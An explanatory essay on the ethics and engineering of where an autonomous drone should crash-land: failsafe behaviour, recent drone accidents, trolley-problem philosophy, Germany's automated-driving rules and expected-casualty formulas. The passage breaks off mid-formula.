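# Machine ethics for autonomous drones in emergencies: choosing where to crash-land, and whether learned AI can make moral judgments

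## What a drone does when it can no longer fly safely

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose software chooses its actions for at least part of the flight, including in an emergency. Companies already use such aircraft to deliver parcels, and air taxis may follow within a decade. Suppose a delivery drone loses most of its power over a town and has to come down, with just enough control left to reach a park, a road or the roof of a shop. There may be children in the park, and there are certainly cars on the road. The roof is probably empty, but it may not hold, and nobody knows who is under it.

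When a crewed aircraft can no longer fly safely, the pilot would choose where to crash-land. In an uncrewed aircraft, software may have to make that choice, which affects who gets hurt. The case therefore interests people who work on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines whose behaviour meets moral standards. At present, though, the usual responses of drones in this position involve very little choosing.

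### The ordinary responses

A failsafe is an action that a drone's software takes by itself when it detects a fault, such as a low battery, a lost radio link or a poor estimate of position. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a manual page for a widely used open-source autopilot, lists these actions in order of severity, from a warning message up to "flight termination", which turns off the controllers and can open a parachute. In most failsafes, the drone first hovers (or circles, if it has fixed wings) for a set number of seconds so that a person on the ground can notice the problem and take over. If nobody does, the software carries out the action configured for that fault. If two simultaneous faults call for different actions, it carries out the more severe one.

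| Response | What the drone does | What fixes the landing place |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Holds its position, or circles | Nothing yet: this only delays the landing |
| Return home | Flies back to a home position, usually the take-off point | The operator, before the flight |
| Fly to a stored site | Flies to the nearest of several sites in memory | The operator chose the sites; distance selects one |
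| Land at once | Descends where it is | Its position when the response begins |
| Open a parachute | Shuts down its controllers and drifts down | Its position, then the wind |
| Cut the motors | Falls | Its position and speed |

Only returning home and flying to a stored site take the drone away from the ground roughly beneath it, and even these offer little choice of where to land. *Rally Points*, from the manual of another open-source autopilot, ArduPilot, explains that home may be too far away or "an area full of people or property". The operator therefore stores alternative sites, and in an emergency the drone heads for the closest. One setting in PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)* similarly sends the drone directly to the nearest stored point or to home. Bystanders are considered only when the sites are chosen before take-off, so the drone will fly to the nearest site even if a school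 sports day has since started there.

The PX4 autopilot software can estimate how long the trip home will take, add a safety margin, and turn the aircraft back when the total reaches the flight time left in the battery. This calculation doesn't factor in the people on the ground.

A drone also has fewer options as it loses information about its position. In autonomous flight, the software needs a valid global position and a home position to send the drone home. If either is missing, it falls back to landing, which needs at least a local position estimate. Without that estimate, the drone just descends. A drone in serious trouble may therefore have lost the information needed to choose where to come down.

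If the drone over the town is set to land at once, it comes down on the park, the road or the roof, whichever is below. If it is set to return home and lacks the power to get there, it comes down somewhere along the way. It does not compare the three places in either case.

### The task a pilot used to do

Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, who work on aerospace systems and robotics at Queensland University of Technology, describe how a pilot handles a serious problem in a June 2026 article that ScienceAlert republished from The Conversation. The pilot uses training and experience to assess the situation, finds a suitable place to land, and guides the aircraft there with as little risk as possible to people nearby. In an autonomous aircraft, they claim, that responsibility shifts from the pilot to the aircraft.

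Mejias and Roberts break the task into three jobs. The aircraft has to find possible landing sites and the people, vehicles and buildings around them, using information that may be incomplete or out of date within seconds. It has to decide which site carries the lowest risk. Then it has to get there, possibly with a damaged airframe or in bad weather. Mejias and Roberts insist that these jobs belong to a single system, which seems right because a perfect landing site is no use to an aircraft that cannot reach it. They also point out that the safest site is not always the closest one. The failsafe rule about stored sites selects by distance, so it does not weigh the risks as a pilot would.

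The article, a short piece for general readers, describes what such an aircraft would need to do but names none in service that does it. "Responsibility" can also mean either the task of choosing a landing place or the blame for a bad choice. The task can pass to software, but it is much less clear whether the blame can, and Mejias and Roberts don't argue that it can.

### Two failures in 2026

On the evening of 25 May 2026, about 1,000 light-show drones were flying over Cockle Bay for the Vivid Sydney festival when dozens began to fall out of formation. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation notice, 89 drones were lost and no one was injured (ATSB, 2026). *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* reported that 83 went into the harbour and six came down on land or structures, including a bridge (Cove, 2026).

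SkyMagic, the British company that flew the show, told SBS News in *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show* that an unforeseen change in radio frequency had reduced the drones' positional accuracy, and a number of them started fail-safe landings. Some hit the geofence, a virtual perimeter around the show, where they shut down and fell into the water. In a statement included in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, SkyMagic said that its pilots ordered the whole fleet to stop and hover, assessed the situation, and then sent the unaffected drones home. The fleet therefore used most of the responses in the table, including hovering, landing, returning home and cutting the motors.

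The cause is not settled. SkyMagic later spoke of outside interference, but the ATSB notice offers no finding, and the final report is expected in the last quarter of 2026. Accounts also differ on how close the drones came to hitting people. The company says no drone crossed the safety boundary, while a witness in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* (2026) described one falling within metres of people. Both could be true if the boundary ran close to the crowd. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a drone compared the water with the wharf. The drones that fell were running fixed responses to a bad position signal, and where they fell depended on where they were at the time.

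The second failure involved a single, much heavier aircraft, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone weighing about 80 pounds (36 kg). On 20 November 2026 it delivered shampoo to a back garden in Huntington Woods, outside Detroit. The local television station WXYZ reported in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods garage* that the customer watched the drone climb straight up into a fibre-optic line and lose a propeller. It lurched about "like a sick bird", he said, and ended up wedged between the roof of the neighbour's garage and an electrical cable. It damaged some shingles but hurt no one.

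The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, opened an investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had not decided whether to do the same when Mint published *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. The collision with the cable is well attested, but explanations of why the drone failed to avoid it are still guesswork. In WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, Michael Healander, who runs a company that helps coordinate drone traffic, including Amazon's, mentioned poorly mapped places and suggested more detection equipment on the aircraft. This is consistent with a similar accident a year earlier. Thubron's *Amazon drone cuts internet cable in Texas, triggering FAA investigation* describes an MK30 that snagged and broke a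 cable in Waco; Amazon suggested that the cable was too thin for the drone to recognise. That drone then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", a built-in response that puts the aircraft on the ground immediately.

An emergency landing here means a descent during which the aircraft can still influence where it comes down. The drone that hit the garage in Michigan probably could not, since the customer described it as out of control. Still, the garage's owner asked what would have happened if it had been a summer evening, with his family and their dogs in the yard. Amazon makes nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day. If one in a million ended in an emergency landing, Amazon alone would have about two a year.

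### Who or what decides

Amazon calls the MK30 "highly autonomous", and people use the same word loosely for light-show drones. An automatic system makes a fixed response to a trigger, such as landing when the battery falls below a threshold. An autonomous one assesses the situation and selects an action. The drones in ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, the official report on a 2023 show at Docklands in Melbourne, were automatic. They flew through timed waypoints that people had programmed and had no sensors for avoiding one another. The distinction blurs in places, because an autopilot that estimates its own time to get home is doing a bit of assessing, but a drone that surveys a park, a road and a roof and selects one is clearly autonomous.

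How much a human influences the outcome also varies, and the Docklands flight covered the whole range in under three minutes. The remote pilot, the person on the ground who controls or supervises the aircraft, decided to launch 500 drones at 18:30. The wind was already above their published limit, and over the show area it was more than twice that limit. The pilot didn't know that the computer displayed the wind speed. After launch, the drones flew themselves while the pilot supervised and watched the errors accumulate. At 18:31:43 the pilot ordered the swarm to hold position, but had not selected any aircraft to receive the order. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone still in contact. Then, in the twenty seconds from 18:32:30, the computer lost its connection to almost 400 drones, and no human could control them after that. Some were holding position, some were heading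 back, and some were landing where they were. Of the 500 drones, 427 ended up in the water.

A supervisor who is still connected may not help much either. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) summarises the NTSB's final report on a holiday show in 2024. The crew had misplaced the flight area by 59 feet, bringing it closer to the spectators, and the pilot had not updated the geofence. The pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the show continue, judging that intervening might create further hazards. Less than a minute into its flight, one drone hit a seven-year-old boy at about 45 miles per hour, and he needed open-heart surgery.

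Programmers can write the drone's behaviour as explicit rules, such as never landing on a road, or descending when the battery falls to a certain level. Or they can build a learned system by fitting a model to data, for instance by giving it thousands of aerial photographs that people have labelled and adjusting it until it labels new ones correctly. Researchers in machine ethics call these two approaches top-down and bottom-up. Top-down designers turn a moral theory or a list of principles into instructions, while bottom-up designers have the machine extract a pattern from examples, such as people's answers to hard cases.

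Anyone can read a written rule and argue with it before the flight, but nobody can write one for every situation. A learned system will produce an answer even in situations its designers never thought of, but it may be hard to tell why it gave that answer or whether the answer is any good. A drone can use both. It might use a learned system to spot people in a camera image and a written rule to decide what to do about them, so you can't infer much about where a drone's priorities came from just because it "uses AI".

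James Moor, a philosopher of computing, sorted machines into four kinds according to how ethics comes into their behaviour. The loosest kind is the ethical impact agent, a machine whose operation has moral consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. The drone on the garage in Huntington Woods is one because it could have landed on someone. Implicit ethical agents, such as the show drones that shut down at the geofence, have safety built into their design. People had decided beforehand that it was better to lose a drone than to risk the crowd, and the drones carried out that decision without representing it.

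An explicit ethical agent works with moral considerations directly. The drone over the town would be one if its software described the harm that could follow in the park, on the road and on the roof, and chose a landing place by comparing them, whether by counting expected casualties or by ranking the harms. Moor's last kind, the full ethical agent, can do that and also has consciousness, intentions and free will, as people do. Such a drone could presumably conclude that its makers' ranking was wrong and answer for acting on its own view. No such drone exists, and philosophers disagree about whether one could. The kinds can overlap in a single machine. An 80-pound drone that compares the park with the road may also carry a parachute, and it can still hurt someone when it comes down.

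## Why landing where fewer people are is a moral choice

Philosophers have discussed this choice since Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described a pilot whose aeroplane is about to crash and who is deciding whether to steer from a more to a less inhabited area. She compared the pilot with a judge facing rioters who will take revenge on one section of the community unless a culprit is found for a crime. Nobody knows who did it, and the judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

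The pilot and the judge both seem to be trading a few lives for many. Yet we say without hesitation that the pilot should steer away from the crowd, while most of us are appalled at what the judge is considering. The British philosopher Philippa Foot wanted to know why we judge the two cases differently.

To make the cases match, she replaced the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only stay on a track with five men on it or steer onto a track with one, and she gave the rioters five hostages. The tram case developed into the trolley problem. It is simpler than the aeroplane case because anyone on the chosen track is certain to die, whereas a pilot heading for the edge of town might hit nobody.

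### Why the pilot may steer but the judge may not frame

One answer is the doctrine of double effect, which Catholics have used in arguments about abortion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the principle is that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong.

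The pilot foresees that someone on the edge of town may die, but the plan doesn't require a death, and it would be better if the field turned out to be empty. The judge's plan, however, fails unless the innocent man dies. Foot illustrates this difference with the tram: if the man on the side track finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives, the driver doesn't jump down and kill him with a crowbar. If the judge's victim proved hard to hang, the judge would have to kill him another way.

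She had once found this conclusive, but in the paper she gives double effect only a minor role. In her counterexample, a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. His death would be of no use to anyone, so it would be purely a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong.

So Foot instead distinguishes duties not to injure people (negative duties) from duties to help them (positive duties). The tram driver will injure someone whichever track he takes, so his two negative duties conflict, and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one man to help others. Since our duty not to injure people is generally stronger than our duty to help them, the driver's case doesn't justify the judge's choice.

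The pilot is in the same position as the driver. An autonomous drone has no pilot to hold the duty, but its operator launched it, so if it falls on the people in the park, the operator can hardly claim to have merely failed to rescue them. Foot's reasoning therefore seems to apply to whoever launched the aircraft or decided how it would behave in an emergency.

Step by step, the case for steering looks like this:

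1. The aircraft is coming down and is likely to harm someone.
2. The pilot or the software can move the danger elsewhere, and may do so.
3. Moving it doesn't use anyone as a means.
4. Fewer people would come to harm in the new place, which is a reason to choose it.
5. So the aircraft should go there.

Every step before the conclusion has its critics.

### Whether the choice has to arise at all

Luuk van Dijk founded Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control systems for autonomous air taxis. He told the aviation magazine Flying, for its article *How Will Self-Flying Aircraft Make Ethical Choices?*, that nobody should build a system that has to "choose every time it lands, who to kill". He pointed out that human pilots rarely get to weigh two bad options calmly either. An aircraft can avoid anything it can see, whereas a car has few ways to swerve. A machine can also keep a plan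 ready for a failure at any moment, while a human crew would have to notice the fault and work through a checklist.

This is hard to fault as engineering advice, since a drone that always stays within reach of an empty field will seldom have to choose between victims. But planning ahead still involves choosing a place to land. If the drone over the town has already selected the shop roof in case a motor fails, somebody has supplied a reason for choosing the roof over the park.

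Staying within reach of empty ground also has drawbacks, such as longer flights or no deliveries to some streets, and sometimes there will be people on that ground. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), an expert panel appointed by the transport minister, likewise wanted engineers to design self-driving vehicles so that dilemmas don't arise. But it accepted that nobody can yet prevent every accident, and concluded that programmers therefore have to make some decisions beforehand.

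Decisions about where to crash-land will mostly be choices between risks. For example, a drone might land on a roof, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone under it, rather than in a park, with a 1 in 50 chance of hitting someone there. Nobody has picked out a victim, but the choice puts whoever is under the roof in more danger to reduce the danger to people in the park.

### Moving the danger onto someone else

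*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) challenges Foot on whether one may do that to a person. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, imagined that the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. If the passer-by does nothing, five people die, but he hasn't killed them. If he turns the trolley, then by Foot's reasoning he injures one person to help five, as the judge does. Thomson thought it was still permissible for him to turn it.

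Her explanation is that we may redirect something that already threatens many people so that it threatens fewer, as long as how we do it doesn't violate an important right of those few. She calls this a "distributive exemption". If lethal fumes are already drifting towards a hospital room with five patients, for example, we may deflect them towards a room with one. The exemption doesn't cover making the gas in Foot's hospital, because that creates a new danger to the sixth patient.

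A falling drone is a danger that already exists, so steering it seems acceptable. But the drone might be able to avoid the park only by dropping its parcel on the road. The parcel was already falling as part of the drone, but once released it is arguably a new danger. Thomson admits that it will sometimes be unclear what counts as the same threat and thinks it a mistake to look for more precision, but a programmer would have to decide anyway.

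Kamm (2024), in a lecture on the trolley problem, says that the problem should include cases such as sending the trolley down a slope towards someone far from any track. Everyone under a drone is in that person's position, because aircraft don't run on tracks. Thomson doubts that track workers ever agree to die for people on another track, and she thinks that turning the trolley would be just as acceptable if all six people were children. If she is right, the lack of tracks doesn't rule out steering a drone, even though the people below, unlike track workers, never took a job with that risk.

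In Thomson's view, a promise can make it wrong to turn a runaway trolley towards fewer people. In one variant, a mayor has put picnic tables on a disused track and guaranteed hospital patients that no trolley will ever come that way. A patient is having lunch there when the runaway trolley appears, and the mayor is standing by the switch. Thomson thought it was clear that he may not turn the trolley, and was surprised that some people disagreed. Spectators who stand where the organisers of a drone show have told them to stand are much like the patient. If the operator sent failing drones into that area, even to avoid a larger crowd outside it, he would be breaking a guarantee that the spectators had relied on.

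Thomson also thought that turning the trolley wrongs the person on the side track, even when it is permissible, because that person never agreed to be sacrificed. This would explain why a drone operator might owe an injured person an apology and compensation after an emergency landing, even if the software made the best choice available.

By 2008, according to *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011), Thomson had changed her mind about the passer-by and believed that he may not turn the trolley onto the one workman. A chapter summary from Oxford University Press explains her reasoning. If the switch had a third setting that would send the trolley into the passer-by himself, he wouldn't be obliged to choose it, but if he was unwilling to sacrifice his own life, he could not permissibly sacrifice the workman's instead. Sacrificing the workman is no more acceptable when the third setting doesn't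 exist.

*Thomson's Trolley Problem* disputes Thomson's later position but confirms that she no longer thought she had been right to reject Foot's solution. Foot's solution still allows the driver to turn the trolley, so her change of mind matters less for an operator whose own drone is failing than for an outsider. It would matter, for example, if a traffic-control service took control of another company's falling drone and steered it onto someone who had been safe.

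### Using a person as a means

A drone that lands on a road to spare the people in a park doesn't normally use the person on the road to save them. Thomson's test is whether you could still have saved the others if that person had vanished just beforehand. The drone could still have landed on the road, but a surgeon who cuts up a healthy visitor to provide organs for five patients couldn't have saved them without the visitor's body.

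The test gives an odd result in another of Thomson's cases, where the side track loops back to the main one. The trolley would come round and hit the five if the body of the one, a very large man, didn't stop it, so saving them now depends on his being there. Thomson couldn't believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, and concluded that the idea of using someone can't explain what is wrong with the surgeon's plan.

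A similar case could arise with a fast fixed-wing drone that will slide along a road into a bus queue unless it hits an occupied parked car. A cautious designer might forbid any plan that works only because somebody is in the way. If Thomson is right, this ban would sometimes lead to deaths for no good reason. But such cases must be rare, and a simple rule that people can check may be worth the loss.

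### Whether five people count for more than one

The American philosopher John Taurek rejected even the claim that fewer victims is better. His *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) borrows one of Foot's examples, in which a doctor has enough of a scarce drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Foot thought we would obviously save the five. G. E. M. Anscombe had already objected, in a reply to Foot's essay, that if the one patient gets the drug, none of the five can complain of being wronged.

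Taurek goes further. He imagines telling the patient, whom he calls David, that five people dying is worse than David dying. David can reasonably ask, "Worse for whom?" It is worse for each of the five, but for David his own death is worse. Nobody suffers all five deaths, since each person loses one life, just as David would. If Taurek knew none of them, he would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five. A drone that followed his reasoning would choose at random between endangering five people in the park and one on the road.

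Thomson noted that Taurek was asking whom to help, while a trolley driver has to decide whom to harm. She thought Taurek might still want the driver to toss a coin, but she was far from certain. Foot's argument about the pilot depends only on the idea that someone who has to injure people should injure as few as possible, which she saw as the only rational course. It doesn't require five deaths to be worse in some impersonal sense.

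Taurek also relies heavily on what people may do for themselves. He argues that if a man may save his own arm when he could have saved a stranger's life, then a third party may save the man's arm too. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asks whether some difference between the man and the third party would oblige only the third party to save the life. An obvious candidate is that the arm isn't the third party's. Software in an empty drone is always in the third party's position, because it can't be injured and has no friends in the park.

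Teaching notes from Pomona College object that if one life counts for something, and a second life on the same side adds nothing, then the second person seems to count for nothing. Taurek would answer that people's value doesn't add up like this. The notes also question whether flipping a coin is the only way to treat people equally. They consider giving each person an equal share of the chances, which one could do by drawing one of the six names at random and saving that person's side. The five would then be saved five times out of six, and the one would still have a chance.

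Taurek's argument has more force when many people face a small loss and one person faces a large one. Suppose one landing site has a single farm worker with a 1 in 10 chance of dying, and another has a crowd of 1,000 people, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 at the farm and 0.2 in the crowd, so landing at the farm would minimise expected deaths. Taurek would have us compare the farm worker with each member of the crowd, none of whom stands to lose nearly as much. He says that many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. But he doesn't say that we must always spare the person with the most to lose.

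Still, a 1 in 5,000 chance of death differs from a headache because sometimes it kills someone. Across a thousand such emergencies, choosing the crowd would kill about 200 people and choosing the farm about 100. This makes the crowd's share of the danger look less trivial, though it doesn't refute Taurek, who refuses to add up deaths at all.

### One landing and a standing rule

A pilot chooses where to crash-land at most once, but software applies the same rule in every emergency. That rule has to be acceptable to people who don't yet know whether they will be among those it puts at risk.

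Taurek imagines a volcano erupting on an island. The captain of a coastguard ship can go first to the many people at the north end or to the few in the south. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north, because the ship belongs to all the islanders. If they didn't know beforehand where they would be, they could all have agreed to a policy of saving the larger number. They could agree because the policy gives each of them the best chance of rescue, without anyone having to accept that his own death would be the lesser evil.

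The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving took a similar position in its twenty rules for automated road vehicles. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. A drone under such a rule couldn't favor children over adults, even if surveys showed that people wanted it to. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but under it, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

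The commission reconciles these by distinguishing decisions made before an accident from those made during one. Before an accident, nobody knows who the victims will be, so programming that lowers every road user's risk equally is in the interest of everyone, including the people it will eventually harm. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone in advance although it will harm a few. Once particular people are in danger, the commission does not allow one of them to be sacrificed to save several others, citing a 2006 ruling of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

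Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a decision between one human life and another. These depend too much on the actual situation, including people's unpredictable behaviour, to be standardised or programmed in a way that is ethically beyond question. The commission notes that under German law a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court reaches that verdict afterwards, with all the circumstances before it, and the verdict can't easily be turned into an instruction for future cases. This argument has some merit, because we forgive a pilot partly for having only seconds to decide, and that excuse doesn't cover a programmer who may have had years.

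It is less clear what Rule 8 requires of a programmer. A drone without a rule for dilemmas will land at once or head for its nearest stored site, and someone will have chosen that behaviour too. The commission considered the case where several lives are already in imminent danger and all that matters is saving as many innocent people as possible, which is very close to the situation of Foot's pilot. It thought it might be reasonable to demand the course of action that kills the fewest people, but its members couldn't agree and they recommended further study.

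These rules are about cars and aren't binding. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Guidance notes on automated driving published*, describes them as recommendations to industry that might also guide German courts on liability. In August 2017, the federal government adopted an action plan to implement them, according to the firm's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

The condition about equal measure is also harder to meet in the air. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians move around, so a rule that protects the larger group will favour most of them at one time or another, but people's homes stay where they are. Taurek noticed this problem in his island example. If most people live in the north, the southerners know in advance that the ship will nearly always go north. They would be paying for a service that mainly rescues other people, and it would be sophistry to tell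 them that the policy shows equal concern for everyone.

In an invented example, a town has twenty emergency aircraft landings a year. Each has a 1 in 20 chance of killing someone in the centre, where 95,000 people live, and a 1 in 100 chance on the outskirts, where 5,000 live. Sending every aircraft to the outskirts instead of the centre reduces the expected deaths from one a year to one every five years. But it gives an average resident of the outskirts a 1 in 25,000 chance of dying this way each year. That is nearly four times the risk an average resident of the centre would face if every aircraft landed there, which is about 1 in 95,000.

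The stored landing sites in today's autopilots could have the same effect on a smaller scale, since every failing drone in the area heads for the same few points.

Taurek thought that the southerners might hold out for a truly equal share, a lower contribution, or some benefit from elsewhere. The people on the outskirts could similarly ask operators to rotate between sites that are almost equally safe, pay into a local fund, or route fewer flights over them. In a footnote, Taurek considered the reply that such things even out because the outskirts will do better from some other public decision, but he despaired of finding a clear argument in it. The unfairness seems real, but it is a better argument for compensation than for landing in the centre, which in this example would kill four more people every five years.

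### An empty aircraft, and one with passengers

Part of the problem is easier when the aircraft carries no people. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving discusses a car on a hillside road that comes upon children playing. A human driver could choose to drive over the cliff and die in their place. The commission is uneasy about a programmer making that choice for whoever is in the car, even if it is the right one. A drone's software can wreck the aircraft without sacrificing anyone on board.

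Thomson's later argument also clearly supports sacrificing an empty drone rather than endangering a person. The passer-by could refuse to throw himself under the trolley because he would die, but the drone's operator would lose only a machine. An operator that risks hitting a walker to avoid losing the drone in a reservoir is endangering a stranger to save itself money. Rule 7 of the German report similarly requires programmers to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people.

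A drone that followed this reasoning would crash-land early, even if that meant losing the aircraft. If a motor starts to fail over open water, the drone should probably come down there rather than cross several streets on its way home.

Damage to property can still hurt people indirectly. The commission mentions an oil spill from a road tanker and the collapse of a city's power grid, and admits that these cases raise doubts about any general rule. It adopted the rule anyway, because it was feasible and would prevent the most harm in most cases. An aircraft that comes down on a power line or starts a fire on a roof could raise the same doubts.

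The choice becomes difficult again when the aircraft carries passengers. An air taxi with four people aboard might be able to reach only a river, where all four would probably drown, or a footpath, where it would probably kill a pedestrian. Minimising deaths favours the footpath. But the last sentence of Rule 9 forbids those who take part in creating the risks of travel from sacrificing people who don't. Foot also allowed that it might matter whether the person about to suffer is "uninvolved in the threatened disaster".

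The walker has an understandable claim to be spared, because the passengers chose to fly and benefited from it, while nobody asked him to accept the risk. But buying a ticket means accepting that the aircraft might crash, which is not the same as agreeing to be the one who dies when it does. Thomson made a similar point about track workers. One of the passengers might also be a small child who did not choose to fly. And the walker may take an air taxi to work every morning, in which case he is uninvolved today only by chance.

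The commission also holds that nobody has a duty to give up their life for others merely because they are using a vehicle, and that protecting oneself doesn't automatically rank below protecting the innocent. It then repeats that people who take part in the risk must not sacrifice those who don't, but doesn't explain how to apply both principles to a case like the air taxi.

Perhaps "sacrifice" should cover only landings that are very likely to kill or badly injure a bystander, while smaller risks can be weighed against the danger to the passengers. Otherwise the air taxi would have to land in the river and drown four people to spare the walker a one in a million chance of a broken leg. Under this reading, the taxi may aim for a large field where he might be, but not for the footpath when he is on it. Most real cases will fall between these two, and neither Foot nor the commission says how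 likely the harm to him has to be before the taxi must land in the river instead.

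## Calculating the expected harm at each landing site

Engineers usually measure the danger of a landing in expected casualties. They multiply the number of people harmed in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then add the results. To get expected deaths, they count only the people killed. If landing on a certain street carries 0.005 expected deaths, a thousand such landings would kill about five people.

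The calculation for the drone over the town starts with the sites the drone can still reach. For each site, it requires estimates of where the drone might land if it misses, how many people are at the site and in those other places, and how badly the drone would hurt them.

### What the drone can still reach

Poissant, Castano and Xu (2018), in *Ground Impact and Hazard Mitigation for Safer UAV Flight Response*, calculate the reachable area for a small fixed-wing drone whose engine has stopped. The drone glides, trading height for distance at a steady rate, and any turn uses up some of the height:

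distance = (starting height − height lost in the turn) × airspeed ÷ sink rate

A hypothetical drone 120 m up, flying at 20 m/s and sinking at 2 m/s, can cover 1,200 m straight ahead. To go back the way it came, it has to make a half-turn. If it banks at 45 degrees, it loses about 18 m of height in the turn and has enough left to fly roughly 1,000 m. If it can only bank at 5 degrees, the half-turn would need about 147 m of height, so the drone would hit the ground before completing it. The software repeats this calculation for every heading to outline the reachable area.

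If the rudder and ailerons jam as well, the drone can't turn, and the area it can reach shrinks to a line straight ahead. The drone can still influence where along that line it comes down by pitching its nose up or down.

These equations assume there is no wind. A steady 10 m/s headwind would halve the invented drone's range in that direction, from 1,200 m to 600 m. The equations also don't suit multi-rotor drones, which fall if their motors stop. For a multi-rotor with a failing battery, the range is roughly its speed multiplied by its remaining flying time.

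### From population density to expected deaths

For each site the drone could aim for, the expected number of deaths is

E = Σ p × D × A × (1 − s) × k

The Σ means the software does the multiplication for every place the drone might come down and adds up the results. In the invented example below, the drone is certain to reach whichever site it aims for, so each sum has only one term.

| Symbol | Meaning | Park | Housing area |
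|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the drone comes down there | 1 | 1 |
| D | People per square metre | 0.0002 (200 per km²) | 0.004 (4,000 per km²) |
| A | Area the drone strikes | 10 m² | 10 m² |
| s | Share of people sheltered by roofs | 0 | 0.75 |
| k | Chance that a person it hits dies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | Expected deaths | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The housing area has twenty times as many people per square kilometre as the park, but landing there is only five times as dangerous, because three-quarters of the people in the housing area are indoors.

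Poissant and colleagues use nearly the same formula, but also multiply by the chance of a failure per flight hour. That factor matters when deciding whether to allow the flight, but it doesn't affect the choice between the park and the houses because the failure has already happened by then.

The struck area is larger than the drone, since a gliding aircraft can hit people at any point in the last couple of metres of descent. Poissant and colleagues add the ground it covers while dropping the final six feet, plus a small buffer. Their dimensions give about 21 m², although they put the area at 77.75 m² without explaining the difference. *Multi-Aircraft Scheduling Optimization in Urban Environments* (2024) uses a circle as wide as the aircraft is long, which would be less than 3 m² for the same drone. Two reasonable-looking methods can therefore give very different estimates of how many people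 a crash would kill. The park would still be better than the houses under either method, unless the drone would drop steeply into one and slide a long way through the other.

The chance that a person dies depends partly on the energy of the impact, which is half the drone's mass times the square of its speed. The drone that Poissant and colleagues simulate weighs 1.2 kg and flies at 20 m/s, giving 240 joules. Amazon's 36 kg MK30 would have thirty times as much energy at that speed, and a roof that stops the small drone might not stop the MK30, so dividing people into sheltered and exposed is a simplification. *Multi-Aircraft Scheduling Optimization in Urban Environments* instead treats trees and buildings as reducing the energy of the impact, so a roof can partly protect the people under it.

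Poissant and colleagues assume that nobody has any shelter and call this conservative. The assumption is cautious for estimating the total danger, but it can lead to the wrong landing site. Suppose the park in the example were busier, with 1,200 people per km², all in the open. Landing there would carry 0.006 expected deaths, compared with 0.005 for the houses. Software that ignored roofs would put the houses at 0.02 and send the drone into the park.

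### The danger of falling short

So far the drone has been certain to arrive. Now suppose that it has only an 80% chance of reaching the original, quiet park, and that otherwise it falls on an open-air crowd of 20,000 people per km². Falling on the crowd would carry 0.1 expected deaths, so heading for the park carries

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0208

This is about four times the figure for the houses, and nearly all of it comes from the 20% chance that the drone falls short. If the houses are directly below and the drone is sure to reach them, the park is better only if the drone's chance of reaching it exceeds about 96%.

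Testers would find it hard to tell whether a damaged drone's chance of success is 97% or 94%. Even with the same fault every time, they would need about 74 emergency flights in a row without a miss to be 95% confident that the success rate was above 96%. In practice, the fault and the wind will differ each time.

The drone can fail before it reaches the landing site, so the route matters too. *Gradient-Guided Search for Autonomous Contingency Landing Planning* (2025) plans a path for an uncrewed aircraft that has lost thrust, and the population under the path is one of the factors it tries to minimize. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) also tries to minimize time in busy airspace, with Washington, D.C., as its test case. With such a planner, a drone might follow a river to the park instead of taking a shorter route over a market.

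### Diverting to the emptiest ground

Poissant and colleagues' software finds the area the drone can reach, looks up the population in each part of it, and steers the drone to the point with the fewest expected deaths. If the drone can still reach its planned destination or, failing that, its starting point, it goes there instead. The calculation takes a few hundredths of a second on an ordinary laptop.

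They tested it on twelve simulated failures during a flight towards the University of Maryland, using an invented population map. Diverting the drone reduced the average number of deaths per 100,000 flight hours from 21.5 to about 1.2. They report this as a 96% reduction, though their averages give about 95%.

When only the engine failed, diverting the drone removed more than 99.9% of the expected deaths. About 12% remained when the drone also couldn't turn, because it could only choose among landing sites along a single line, and even the emptiest of those may not be very empty.

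The simulation can't show how many lives the method would save over a real town, because the population was invented and there was no wind. Poissant and colleagues also left out uncertainty about the numbers in the formula.

### Weighing confidence against distance

Gomez and la Cour-Harbo (2021), in *Emergency Landing Decision Method for Unmanned Aircraft*, propose a simpler function that doesn't count people at all. It gives each candidate site a cost, and the drone goes to the cheapest one:

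cost = α × e^(−μ) × (1 − λ)² ÷ a + (1 − α) × e^μ × R² ÷ b

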